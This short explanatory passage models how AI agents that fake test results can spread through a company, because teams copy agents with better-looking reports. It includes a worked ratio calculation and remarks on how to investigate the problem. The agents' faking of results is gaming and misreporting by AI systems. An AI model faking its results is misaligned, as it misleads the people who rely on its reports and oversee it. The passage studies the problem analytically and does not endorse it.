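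The easiest check is to run a fresh copy of the agent alone. If it fakes results, the company has found a fault and can replace the model. Cheating is the more useful description if the problem keeps growing even though no single agent is getting worse. Suppose 10% of the company's agents fake results, and every month teams copy them 1.2 times as often as honest ones because their reports look better. The ratio of faking to honest agents starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.2 a month. After ten months it is about 0.69 to 1, so about 41% of the agents are faking results.

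Examining the agents one at a time would not explain that rise, because none of them has changed. The investigator would have to count copies and ask why teams prefer the agents that fake test results. If teams kept choosing agents by reported pass rate, deleting the ones that fake results would help only until another one arrived.
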